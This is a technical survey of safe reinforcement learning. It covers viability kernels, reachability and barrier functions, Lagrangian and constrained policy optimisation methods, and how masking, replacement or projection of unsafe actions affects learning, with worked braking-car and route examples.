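An agent that starts in a viable state and uses only viable state-action pairs never fails. If its state is viable at step t, its action by definition leads to a viable state at step t + 1. Every state it visits is therefore viable, and no viable state is a failure state. The agent also never runs out of permitted actions, because every viable state has a policy that avoids failure forever, and that policy's first action is viable.

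This ban is no stricter than necessary, because with deterministic dynamics a single critical action makes eventual failure unavoidable under any policy. Heim and Spröwitz (2018) conclude in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* that a policy can avoid failure from every viable state only if it always chooses viable state-action pairs. Algorithms enforce such a ban by masking the forbidden actions, replacing them or projecting them onto permitted ones.

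The same induction does not work if the check covers only the next step. Such a check ensures that the next state is not a failure, but it does not ensure that any action from that state will pass. If only a negative distance counts as a crash, the car can hold its speed from 6 m to 0 m and pass the check at every step, but at 0 m neither action passes.

Looking further ahead helps, but the horizon must cover the whole stop, which takes ten steps from 10 m/s. Yang and colleagues tested a controller that planned its braking over a limited number of steps. With a short horizon for the safety constraint, the controller crashed from states in which it could have stopped. With a ten-step horizon, it stayed safe from almost every state in the kernel.

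In some systems a short look-ahead is nearly enough. Heim and Spröwitz modelled a runner on a springy leg, with the height of each hop as the state and the leg's landing angle as the action. Almost every landing angle that avoided an immediate fall was also viable. They also compared two leg designs with the same viable states. One had many more viable state-action pairs, so it gave a safe policy much more freedom and more room for entropy.

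### Computing the kernel backwards

On a small grid, the kernel can be found by elimination. Start with K₀, the set of all states that are not failures, and repeatedly remove the states that have no action leading into the remaining set:

Kₖ₊₁ = { s in Kₖ : some action leads from s into Kₖ }

Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for at least k more steps. For the braking car at low speeds, the table gives the smallest distance, in metres, that remains in the set after each pass of the recursion.

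| Speed | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m/s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 m/s | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 m/s | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

At 3 m/s, the car covers 0.3 m in the next step, so the first pass removes all shorter distances. If it brakes, it will then be doing 2 m/s, which after the first pass requires another 0.2 m. The second pass raises the minimum to 0.5 m, and the third raises it to 0.6 m. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the remaining states are the kernel. The kernel determines the critical pairs. At 2 m/s and 0.4 m, braking leads to 1 m/s and 0.2 m, which is viable, but holding speed leads to 2 m/s and 0.2 m, which is not.

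The recursion ends on a finite grid because every pass except the last removes at least one state. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the sets also shrink to the kernel when states are continuous, if the set of safe states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action. It also shows that the kernel is the largest set of safe states in which an agent can remain forever.

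If transitions are random, an action must lead into the viable set with probability 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the action to do so under every possible disturbance. This can leave no viable states, for example if a gust strong enough to knock a drone out of the air could come at any moment. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying safe over a finite horizon.

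*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no question with a learned probability φ(s) that the current policy will ever violate the constraint. φ is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state it is the average of φ over the possible next states. A state is viable in the strict sense if some policy achieves φ = 0 from it.

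### True and verified safe actions

All of this assumes that the designer knows where each action leads. In practice, a safety check can only predict this with a model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true safe action set, which contains every action that is safe in a given state, from the verified safe action set, which contains only those the check can prove safe.

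To verify an action, the check computes a set that contains every state the action might lead to, usually along with some it cannot reach. The action passes only if all of these states are safe and each has a verified way to continue. Every action that passes is therefore safe, so the induction works as before, but the check may also reject some safe actions.

Suppose the designer of the braking car knows only that full braking slows it at between 5 and 10 m/s², depending on how slippery the road is. The check has to assume 5 m/s², and stopping from 10 m/s then takes 10.5 m. On a dry road with the obstacle 11 m away, the car can safely hold its speed for one more step, because 10 m remain and it needs 5.5 m to stop. But holding speed fails the check because 10 m is less than 10.5 m, so the verified set contains only braking.

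Krasowski and colleagues note that the model can be much simpler than the real system as long as it covers all behaviour that matters for safety, including random disturbances and the designer's uncertainty. Without such a model, hard guarantees are impossible. Even small errors can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. Yang and colleagues decide which states are safe using the textbook stopping distance v²/20, which is 5 m at 10 m/s. But their simulated car moves in discrete steps and needs 5.5 m, so at that speed a car 5.2 m from the obstacle crashes even though it is safe according to the formula.

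Other people make the problem harder, since they can hit even a parked car. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers therefore often settle for "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause. That may be reasonable for assigning blame, but it is a weaker guarantee than avoiding collisions.

### When no action passes the check

A verification method may fail to find a safe action in time even though one exists. The usual protection is to pair each verified action with a backup plan, a sequence of further actions that ends in a set of states where the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as standstill. If the next search fails, the agent follows the rest of the old plan. For example, when the car verifies that it can hold its speed at 12 m, its backup plan is to brake until it stops.

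An agent can also end up outside the kernel, perhaps because a disturbance was stronger than modeled. Every policy then leads to failure, but some failures are worse than others, so the agent needs an objective other than avoiding failure. In the example above, braking from 5 m reduced the impact speed from 10 to 3 m/s.

One option is to minimise the worst violation along the path. Ganai and colleagues object that an agent with this objective can commit any number of smaller violations without worsening its objective, and may never return to safety even if it could. Their agent instead minimises the discounted sum of violations. They prove that, in deterministic environments with a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to a state from which it can avoid further violations whenever it can reach one.

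### Sets and reachability values

Heim and Spröwitz ran the backward recursion on a grid of 800 by 800 state-action pairs. This gives the exact kernel of the model, apart from grid error, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six.

A designer does not need the whole kernel, because the induction works in any control-invariant set, meaning a set of safe states in which every state has an action that keeps the agent inside. The states from which the car can stop on a slippery road form such a set. As long as the model covers the real dynamics, a smaller set gives the same guarantee as the full kernel, but it leaves the agent fewer states and actions.

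Krasowski and colleagues computed a control-invariant set for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and bounded disturbances. Agents limited to verified actions never violated the constraint, whereas unrestricted agents still violated it after training had converged.

Reachability analysis can supply these sets. Set-based methods track a simple shape that encloses all possible future states. For most shapes, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but these methods cannot represent every set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles sets of any shape, but Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible for systems with more than four state variables unless the system has special structure.

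Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let h(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is negative exactly in the failure states. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion for deterministic dynamics:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

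A state is viable if V(s) ≥ 0, and an action taken in a viable state is viable if it leads to a state with V(s′) ≥ 0. For the braking car, V is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. When the car is 6 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, V is 0.5 m. Braking keeps V at 0.5 m, but holding speed lowers it to −0.5 m and is therefore not viable. Solving for V exactly gives the entire viability kernel, which is the set of all viable states.

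Reinforcement learning can estimate V from experience, but the equation has more than one solution. A constant lower than every margin also satisfies it, so repeated updates may settle on the wrong answer. Learning methods therefore usually add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ · min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

This version has a unique solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, the solution can have the wrong sign. At 5 m and 10 m/s, where a crash is unavoidable, the true value is −0.5 m. The discounted value is about −0.3 m with γ = 0.99, but about +1.3 m with γ = 0.9, so the car would count as safe.

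### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function B is an alternative to V that a designer can write by hand. It must be negative in every failure state. From every state with B(s) ≥ 0, there must also be an action that achieves

B(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) · B(s)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent takes only such actions, B may shrink towards 0 but never falls below it, so the agent stays safe forever. The guarantee holds only if the designer has shown that a suitable action exists throughout the set, and there is no general recipe for finding B.

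A poor choice of B can also exclude most of the kernel. Yang and colleagues tried B = d − kv², where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed in m/s. With k = 0.5, this requires 50 m at 10 m/s, about nine times the car's real stopping distance.

Even if B equals V, the barrier condition makes the car brake sooner. With κ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the car may give up at most a tenth of its margin per step. Holding speed at 10 m/s uses 1 m of margin per step, so it requires a margin of at least 10 m. The car must start braking when it is closer than 15.5 m, compared with 6.5 m under the reachability condition. In their simulations, the car also slowed earlier under the barrier constraint.

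Early braking may reduce reward, but it avoids abrupt interventions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that controllers derived from reachability are too cautious because they never let the reachability value V fall, so designers usually activate them only near the boundary of the safe set. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes the sudden switch this causes. It also describes a gentler filter that treats V as a barrier function and changes the agent's action as little as possible.

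### Learning the kernel from data

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, learns the backward recursion from recorded data, without a model of the dynamics or new exploration. In each pass, it labels a recorded transition 1 if it involved no violation and the next state belongs to the set from the previous pass, and 0 otherwise. A neural network then estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was to produce a 1 from each state. MoViL removes states with an estimate below 0.1 from the set.

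A state removed by mistake never returns, and its removal may cause the states before it to be removed too. The method therefore keeps a recorded state in pass k if the recording continued safely for at least k steps. The 0.1 threshold can also remove viable states. If braking was the only safe action in a state and the recorded driver braked there 5% of the time, the method will usually remove that state.

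The team tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circular obstacle by steering alone. They compared the learned sets with a numerical solution on a grid of about 331,000 cells. FISOR, an earlier method, learned a discounted reachability value from the same 200,000 transitions. FVI, another reachability method, had access to the true dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
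|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL's safe set overlapped with the reference set by 99.3%. Wang and Zhang prove that the full recursion removes every unviable state if the dynamics are deterministic and the network's errors are small enough. The 0.42% figure for unviable states that remained suggests that the errors were slightly too large, or that the recursion, which stopped after 20 to 23 passes, ended slightly too early. This figure may also understate the problem, because mistakes tend to lie near the boundary of the kernel, and maximising reward often favours going there.

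MoViL was also tested on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. A policy that imitated good recorded trajectories proposed an action, and a second network estimated whether it was viable. If that estimate was below 0.99, the agent chose from ten candidates the one with the lowest predicted cost. Average cost per episode was about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, and every task stayed within the limit of 10. However, the formal objective was zero cost, which the method does not guarantee because the fallback action does not itself have to pass the viability check.

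Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that a learned reachability value can err in either direction, so rare arrangements of obstacles can cause unsafe states to be labelled safe without warning. Their method searches for counterexamples during training and enlarges the claimed safe set only as far as the reachability inequality allows. The claimed set then grows towards the true one from within, so an imperfect network should mostly reject safe states rather than accept unsafe ones.

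## How does a cost limit enter the learning objective?

A limit on expected cost applies to the whole policy, so an agent cannot check each action against it, as it can with a ban on a state. Whether the agent may take the short route today, for example, depends on how often it takes that route on other days. A learning algorithm therefore has to turn the limit into a signal for individual actions. For each unit of cost, most algorithms subtract a penalty from the reward, and they adjust the size of the penalty until average cost matches the limit.

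### A linear program in visit frequencies

The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the sum of μ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in the occupancy measure μ but not in the policy's probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 for turning right at two junctions in a row, and a left turn ends the episode. Always turning left earns 0 and always turning right earns 1. Averaging the probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that turns right half the time at each junction, with an expected return of 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second. Its expected return is 0.5, the average of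 the two original returns.

Frequencies must also be consistent with the environment. The visits to a state equal the episodes that start there, with probability ρ(s′), plus the discounted arrivals from the step before:

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = ρ(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) · μ(s,a)

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use the fact that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s recovers the policy's probability of action a. (In a state that the policy never visits, any probabilities will do.)

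Solving a CMDP therefore means finding non-negative frequencies μ that maximise Σ μ·r, satisfy the flow equations and keep Σ μ·c at or below d. The objective and constraints are all linear in μ, so this is a linear program. In the two-route example, the two frequencies add up to 1 and the short route's frequency is at most 0.2, so the solution is 0.2 for the short route and 0.8 for the other. But a solver needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. A robot that learns from camera images doesn't have a list of its states or a model of the transitions between them, so it needs another method.

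### The multiplier as a price

Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them using a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit d and adds λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Wachi and colleagues point out that the reward and cost value functions merge into one when they share a discount factor. If a designer leaves costs undiscounted, the algorithm can still learn separate values for reward and cost and combine them afterwards.

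Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves for a given λ. In the two-route example, L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2), which gives the following values.

| Price λ | Best route | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | 10 |
| 2 | Short | 8.4 |
| 4 | Either | 6.8 |
| 6 | Long | 7.2 |
| 8 | Long | 7.6 |

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. Such a policy stays within the cost limit, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and D(λ) is at least its Lagrangian. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In this example, that is λ = 4, where the bound of 6.8 equals the reward of the best feasible policy.

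The optimal Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the maximum reward increases as the cost limit rises. Here, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.04 of reward. Above 1, the limit no longer constrains the agent, and the multiplier is 0.

### Zero duality gap

The difference between the lowest upper bound and the best feasible reward is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition).

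The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets. The result is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two policies' rewards and costs. The best reward for the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so the best reward is a concave function of the budget. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the duality gap is zero.

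A budget of zero violates Slater's condition, since no policy can have a cost below zero. The gap may still be zero, as it is in the two-route example with any multiplier of 4 or more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also requires randomised policies. If the agent must always take the same route, the best feasible reward is 6, while the lowest upper bound is still 6.8.

Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match every policy to within an error ε in each state, the optimal value of its dual problem differs from the true optimum by at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They acknowledge that a typical network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so it may not come close to every policy. Their result also applies only to the dual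 problem's value, and finding that value does not by itself produce a policy that achieves it.

### Primal-dual learning

Primal-dual methods learn the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) together. They repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy for the priced reward r − λc with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
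3. Estimate the expected cost J_c from the batch.
4. Change the price to max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Many algorithms raise the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The constrained version uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how little code this requires. If an action gains 3 more reward than average and causes 1 more unit of cost, the update makes it more likely when λ is 2 and less likely when λ is 4.

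Paternain and colleagues analyse a version that solves step 2 almost completely before each update of the Lagrange multiplier. This takes a lot of computation, so most implementations take only a few policy steps per update and change the multiplier slowly. They compared both versions in a grid world with two bridges, where the shorter path uses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when step 2 was solved exactly and shrank more slowly with single policy-gradient steps. The gap grew when the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid as one state, and with the largest blocks the agent never learned the task.

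### Why the policy oscillates

As with a fixed penalty of 4, every policy is optimal when the Lagrange multiplier is 4, so finding the right multiplier isn't enough to identify the right policy.

Suppose the agent always adopts the best route at the current price, the step size is 0.5, and the price starts at 3.95.

| Update | Price | Route | Cost minus budget | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
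| 1 | 3.95 | Short | +0.8 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 4.35 | Long | −0.2 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | Long | −0.2 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 4.15 | Long | −0.2 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 4.05 | Long | −0.2 | 3.95 |

The cycle then repeats. The agent takes the short route in one update out of five, so its average cost is 0.2 and its average reward is 6.8. Both averages are exactly right, but no single policy in the cycle achieves them. A step size of 0.05 would keep the Lagrange multiplier between 3.995 and 4.035, but the policy would still jump between the two routes.

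Changing the policy gradually is not enough to make p and λ settle. Suppose p changes at the rate 4 − λ, the gain from raising p, while λ changes at the rate p − 0.2. These are the equations of a frictionless spring, so p oscillates around 0.2 and λ around 4 indefinitely.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same behaviour in their patrolling task, where every policy is optimal once a visit to either region is worth as much as a visit to the hub. They argue that such ties must be common, because one arises whenever the constrained problem requires a randomised policy. Slow learning makes the swings larger. In one of their runs, the Lagrange multiplier crossed the threshold at about rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about rollout 390,000, and the multiplier kept climbing in between.

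Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions. The first arm gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, but the agent must choose the second at least 70% of the time. The optimal policy therefore chooses the first arm 30% of the time and the second 70%. At the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on the constraint, the two arms score equally, so no split between them is better than another. Over 1,000 updates, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating around the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues' method converged to it, using a small entropy bonus that makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier.

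### Mixtures of past policies

Since the average over the cycle is correct, classical guarantees apply to a mixture policy, which picks a past policy at random and follows it. After enough updates, the mixture's expected reward is within any chosen error of the optimum, and its expected cost is within the same error of the budget.

Lu and colleagues object that a mixture requires storing every past policy and meets the constraint only on average over the policies drawn. The second objection matters more when draws are less frequent. If the agent draws a policy before every trip, the mixture in the two-route example is identical to the 20/80 policy. If a manufacturer instead draws one policy for each robot it ships, one robot in five takes the short route on every trip.

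In a small problem, averaging the occupancy measures would combine the stored policies into one. Averaging neural network weights does not do this, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it difficult to find one network that represents the average policy.

They propose to keep updating the multiplier λ after training. The policy network takes λ as an additional input and learns the best behaviour for each value of λ. During deployment, the agent updates λ from its experience, so λ records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. Under conditions similar to those above, the constraints then hold over the long run with probability 1, and the loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. The method suits a patrol, where the total over a long period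 matters. It is less suitable when each violation does harm, because the agent meets the limit by alternating between policies that break it and policies that stay well within it. The agent must also be able to measure its costs after deployment.

### Damping the price

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) updates the Lagrange multiplier with PID control, a standard engineering remedy for oscillation. The paper points out that the usual update is an integral controller. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is the step size times the sum of all past differences between cost and its limit. This controller reacts late because the sum is at its peak when cost comes down to the limit. The multiplier therefore keeps pushing cost down, and it begins to fall only once cost is below the limit.

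Their PID update adds a proportional term, which responds to cost currently above the limit, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost. In the spring equations, the proportional term acts as friction. It raises the multiplier when p is above 0.2 and lowers it when p is below, so the swings die out and p settles at 0.2. The team reported that the method with these extra terms achieved the best results to date on the Safety Gym benchmark.

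A designer has to tune a separate coefficient for each of the three terms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that good values rarely carry over from one task to another. Their controller lowers the cost target smoothly from the agent's current level to the limit, which avoids a sudden jump in the Lagrange multiplier at the start of training. It also keeps a running estimate of how cost is drifting, whatever the cause, and corrects for the drift before violations accumulate. They report reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, with competitive rewards. Lower cost is an improvement only where the agent would otherwise have exceeded the limit.

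### Constraints inside the policy update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles the constraint analytically within each policy update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) contrasts this with Lagrangian methods, which carry a penalty weight on cost from one update to the next. Each CPO update selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget. The region of nearby policies is called the trust region because the estimates are reliable only there. If no policy in the region is within budget, CPO takes a step that lowers cost instead.

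In the two-route example, suppose an update can change p by at most 0.05. From p = 0.1, CPO moves to 0.15 and then to 0.2, where the cost reaches the budget and it stops. From p = 1, it takes 16 updates to come down to 0.2 and stops there too. It avoids the oscillation because the constraint, rather than a penalty on cost, determines where each step ends. In longer tasks, however, the agent has to estimate from samples how the cost will change, and errors in these estimates can take it over the budget.

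Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe several methods related to CPO. PCPO takes a step that improves reward, then projects the result back onto the feasible set. FOCOPS first finds the ideal new policy without regard to the network, then fits the network to it. CRPO takes steps that raise reward while the estimated cost is acceptable and steps that lower cost while it is not.

Interior-point methods add a barrier to the objective that becomes infinitely steep at the limit. A common choice is to maximise

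J_r + (1/t) · log(d − J_c)

where a larger t makes the barrier thinner. In the two-route example, the optimum is p = 0.2 − 1/(4t), which is 0.15 for t = 5 and 0.195 for t = 50. The rewards are 6.6 and 6.78. The barrier in effect sets a price of 1/(t·(d − J_c)), which depends on the remaining margin. With t = 5, this price is 1 when p = 0, 4 when p = 0.15 and 20 when p = 0.19, so there is one stable policy and no tie. The designer gives up a little reward for this and has to supply a feasible policy to start from, since the logarithm has no value above the budget. Near the limit, a small error in the estimated cost also causes a large error in the price.

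### Penalties for overspending only

A Lagrangian method penalizes every unit of cost, even in episodes that stay within the budget. If the agent's state includes the remaining budget η, an algorithm can penalize only the episodes that exceed the budget. Any standard algorithm can treat the original state s and η together as an ordinary state. The policy and value networks take η as an extra input, and the algorithm updates η after each step. Rewards stay the same while η is at least 0, and the agent receives a penalty once η is negative. The value function propagates this penalty back to earlier steps, so the agent learns that the same s has a lower value when little budget remains.

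In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla and colleagues compared this method with others on a simulated car that drives to goals. During training, their agent had an average return of 2.81 and an average cost of 0.22. CPO and two Lagrangian methods, one with PID control, each had a return of 2.91, but their average costs were between 13.7 and 16.8. An unconstrained agent had a return of 2.96 and a cost of 19.9. At least 99% of the Sauté agent's episodes had no cost, so the rest averaged 22 or more.

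Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, track the cumulative cost of each episode. When it first exceeds the limit, they subtract λ times the cumulative cost from the reward, and after that they subtract λ times each further cost. An episode with total cost Z therefore loses λZ in reward if Z is above the limit and nothing otherwise. They prove that a large enough λ always gives a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. As λ grows without bound, the constraint becomes that the total cost of an episode stays within the limit with probability 1.

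In their worked example, two paths have reward 8 and cost 5, a third, safe path has reward 3 and cost 3, and the limit on expected cost is 4. The agent must take each path at least 10% of the time. When they raised λ in small steps, the penalty on overspending first gave a feasible policy at λ = 1.1, and a Lagrangian penalty did so at 2.6. They count this as an advantage, but both penalties led to the same policy, which takes the safe path 80% of the time and earns 4. The best feasible policy takes the safe path half the time, has an expected cost of exactly 4 and earns 5.5. Both methods miss it for the same reason that a fixed penalty per unit of cost fails in the two-route example.

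A different penalty, applied only to cost above the budget, matches a limit on expected excess cost. Jiang and colleagues prove that each λ corresponds to some such limit, but the designer learns which one only after training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this by combining the two approaches. Their agent has the remaining budget in its state and learns a separate multiplier for each starting budget, using the primal-dual update with average excess in place of average cost. On the car task described earlier, their agent had a return of about 33 with a budget of 25. The best earlier methods that met the budget had returns of 29.1 with a learned model of the environment and 22.1 without one. Their agent also outperformed every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks in the benchmark, and matched or outperformed them on six tasks with speed limits.

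### How much depends on the multiplier

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how return and cost change with the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in the learning objective. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten training runs per multiplier. The multiplier needed to meet the cost limit depended on the task and on the limit itself, and runs with the same multiplier often differed widely.

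An expanded version of the study from 2026 compared the best fixed Lagrange multiplier from this search with multipliers adjusted by gradient and PID updates. The table gives average returns for four simulated running robots under a cost limit of 25, with average costs in brackets.

| Robot | Fixed price | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
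| Walker2d | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return on Hopper and Walker2d, and the PID update had the highest on HalfCheetah and Ant. The fixed penalty weight, chosen to give a cost of about 25, was far too strict for all four robots. On one navigation task, none of the three methods met the limit. The ranking also changed with the cost limit on the same task, so a benchmark with only one limit can be misleading.

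A Lagrange multiplier that adapts during training can outperform the best fixed one. In the first version of the study, updating the multiplier by gradient performed as well as the best fixed value on two navigation tasks and better on two others. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to learning taking a very different course when the multiplier changes during training.

The results for PID control are harder to interpret. The expanded study tested only one setting, with the derivative term switched off, so it is weak evidence of what careful tuning could achieve. But Sootla and colleagues tuned their PID baseline extensively and found no significant difference from the ordinary update. Stooke and colleagues reported gains, as did Zhang and colleagues, so PID control seems to help on some tasks, but not reliably.

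Part of the sensitivity comes from the relative scale of reward and cost. If all rewards in the two-route example were ten times larger, the right Lagrange multiplier would be 40 instead of 4. With a step size of 0.5, a multiplier that starts at zero would need about 100 updates to get there instead of 10, and the agent would exceed the cost limit throughout. Stooke and colleagues therefore propose an update that doesn't depend on this relative scale. The documentation for the software library OmniSafe, in *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that the agent may earn little reward if the multiplier's starting value and step size are too large, and may otherwise violate the constraint.

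*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, to find one that reduces violations without clearly lowering the return. It selects 0.3 for a simple grid task and 1 for a simulated point robot, but no weight meets the criterion for a simulated car. The criterion is strict because meeting a cost limit usually reduces reward.

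How families of algorithms compare also depends on the robot. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) finds Lagrangian methods the safest overall, followed by the CPO family, which kept rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but was less safe on robots with many joints. On robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods had difficulty learning the task at all.

Results vary so much between training runs that a method can meet the cost limit on average and still produce individual agents that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners may need to train with a stricter limit than the one they want the deployed agent to meet.

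## How does a ban on unsafe actions enter the learning update?

A program can enforce a ban on unsafe actions by checking each action before the agent carries it out, so the learning objective needs no penalty for them. This doesn't work for a limit on expected cost, which needs a penalty because no single action breaks it. If the safe action set contains only viable actions, the check is enough to keep the agent safe, but it also affects learning. When the agent proposes one action and carries out another, the designer must choose which one to credit with the reward, and a poor choice can leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

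### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues group the ways to enforce a ban into three kinds. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the safe ones to sum to 1. Replacement lets the agent propose any action and swaps an unsafe one for a fallback, such as braking or a random safe action. Projection moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action.

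Suppose a robot in a corridor can drive at 2, 4, 6 or 8 m/s, and only 2 and 4 are safe. Its policy is a softmax over four scores, one per speed, and gives the speeds probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The action value is 5 for driving at 2 m/s and 8 for driving at 4 m/s. Learning adjusts the scores to raise the average value. The gradient for each score is the probability of that speed times the difference between the value of proposing it and the average value.

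| Method | Drives at 2 | Drives at 4 | Average value | Gradient for 6 | Gradient for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement by 2 m/s | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.6 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Replacement by a random safe speed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 6.65 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.90 | 7.7 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

Under masking, the scores for 6 and 8 m/s have no effect on what the robot does, so their gradient is zero and learning only shifts probability between 2 and 4 m/s. When 2 m/s is the fallback, an unsafe proposal earns a below-average reward of 5, so the update makes such proposals rarer. Under projection, an unsafe proposal earns a reward of 8, the same as proposing 4 m/s, so the update makes 6 and 8 m/s more likely. The robot never drives at those speeds, but it learns to rely on the safeguard and would be dangerous if the safeguard were removed.

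The value update has to match the method too, because the value of the next state is an average over the actions the agent may take there. With masking, the average uses the rescaled probabilities, and algorithms that use a maximum instead consider only the safe actions. With replacement, the update uses the fallback's value for every unsafe proposal, and with projection it uses the value of the nearest safe action. An update that ignored the safeguard would include the values of driving at 6 and 8, which are guesses because the robot never drives at those speeds.

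### Which action goes into the record

After each step, the algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. With masking, it is obvious which action to store, at least when actions are discrete, because the agent carries out the action it chose. With replacement and projection, the algorithm could store either the action the agent chose or the action that was carried out.

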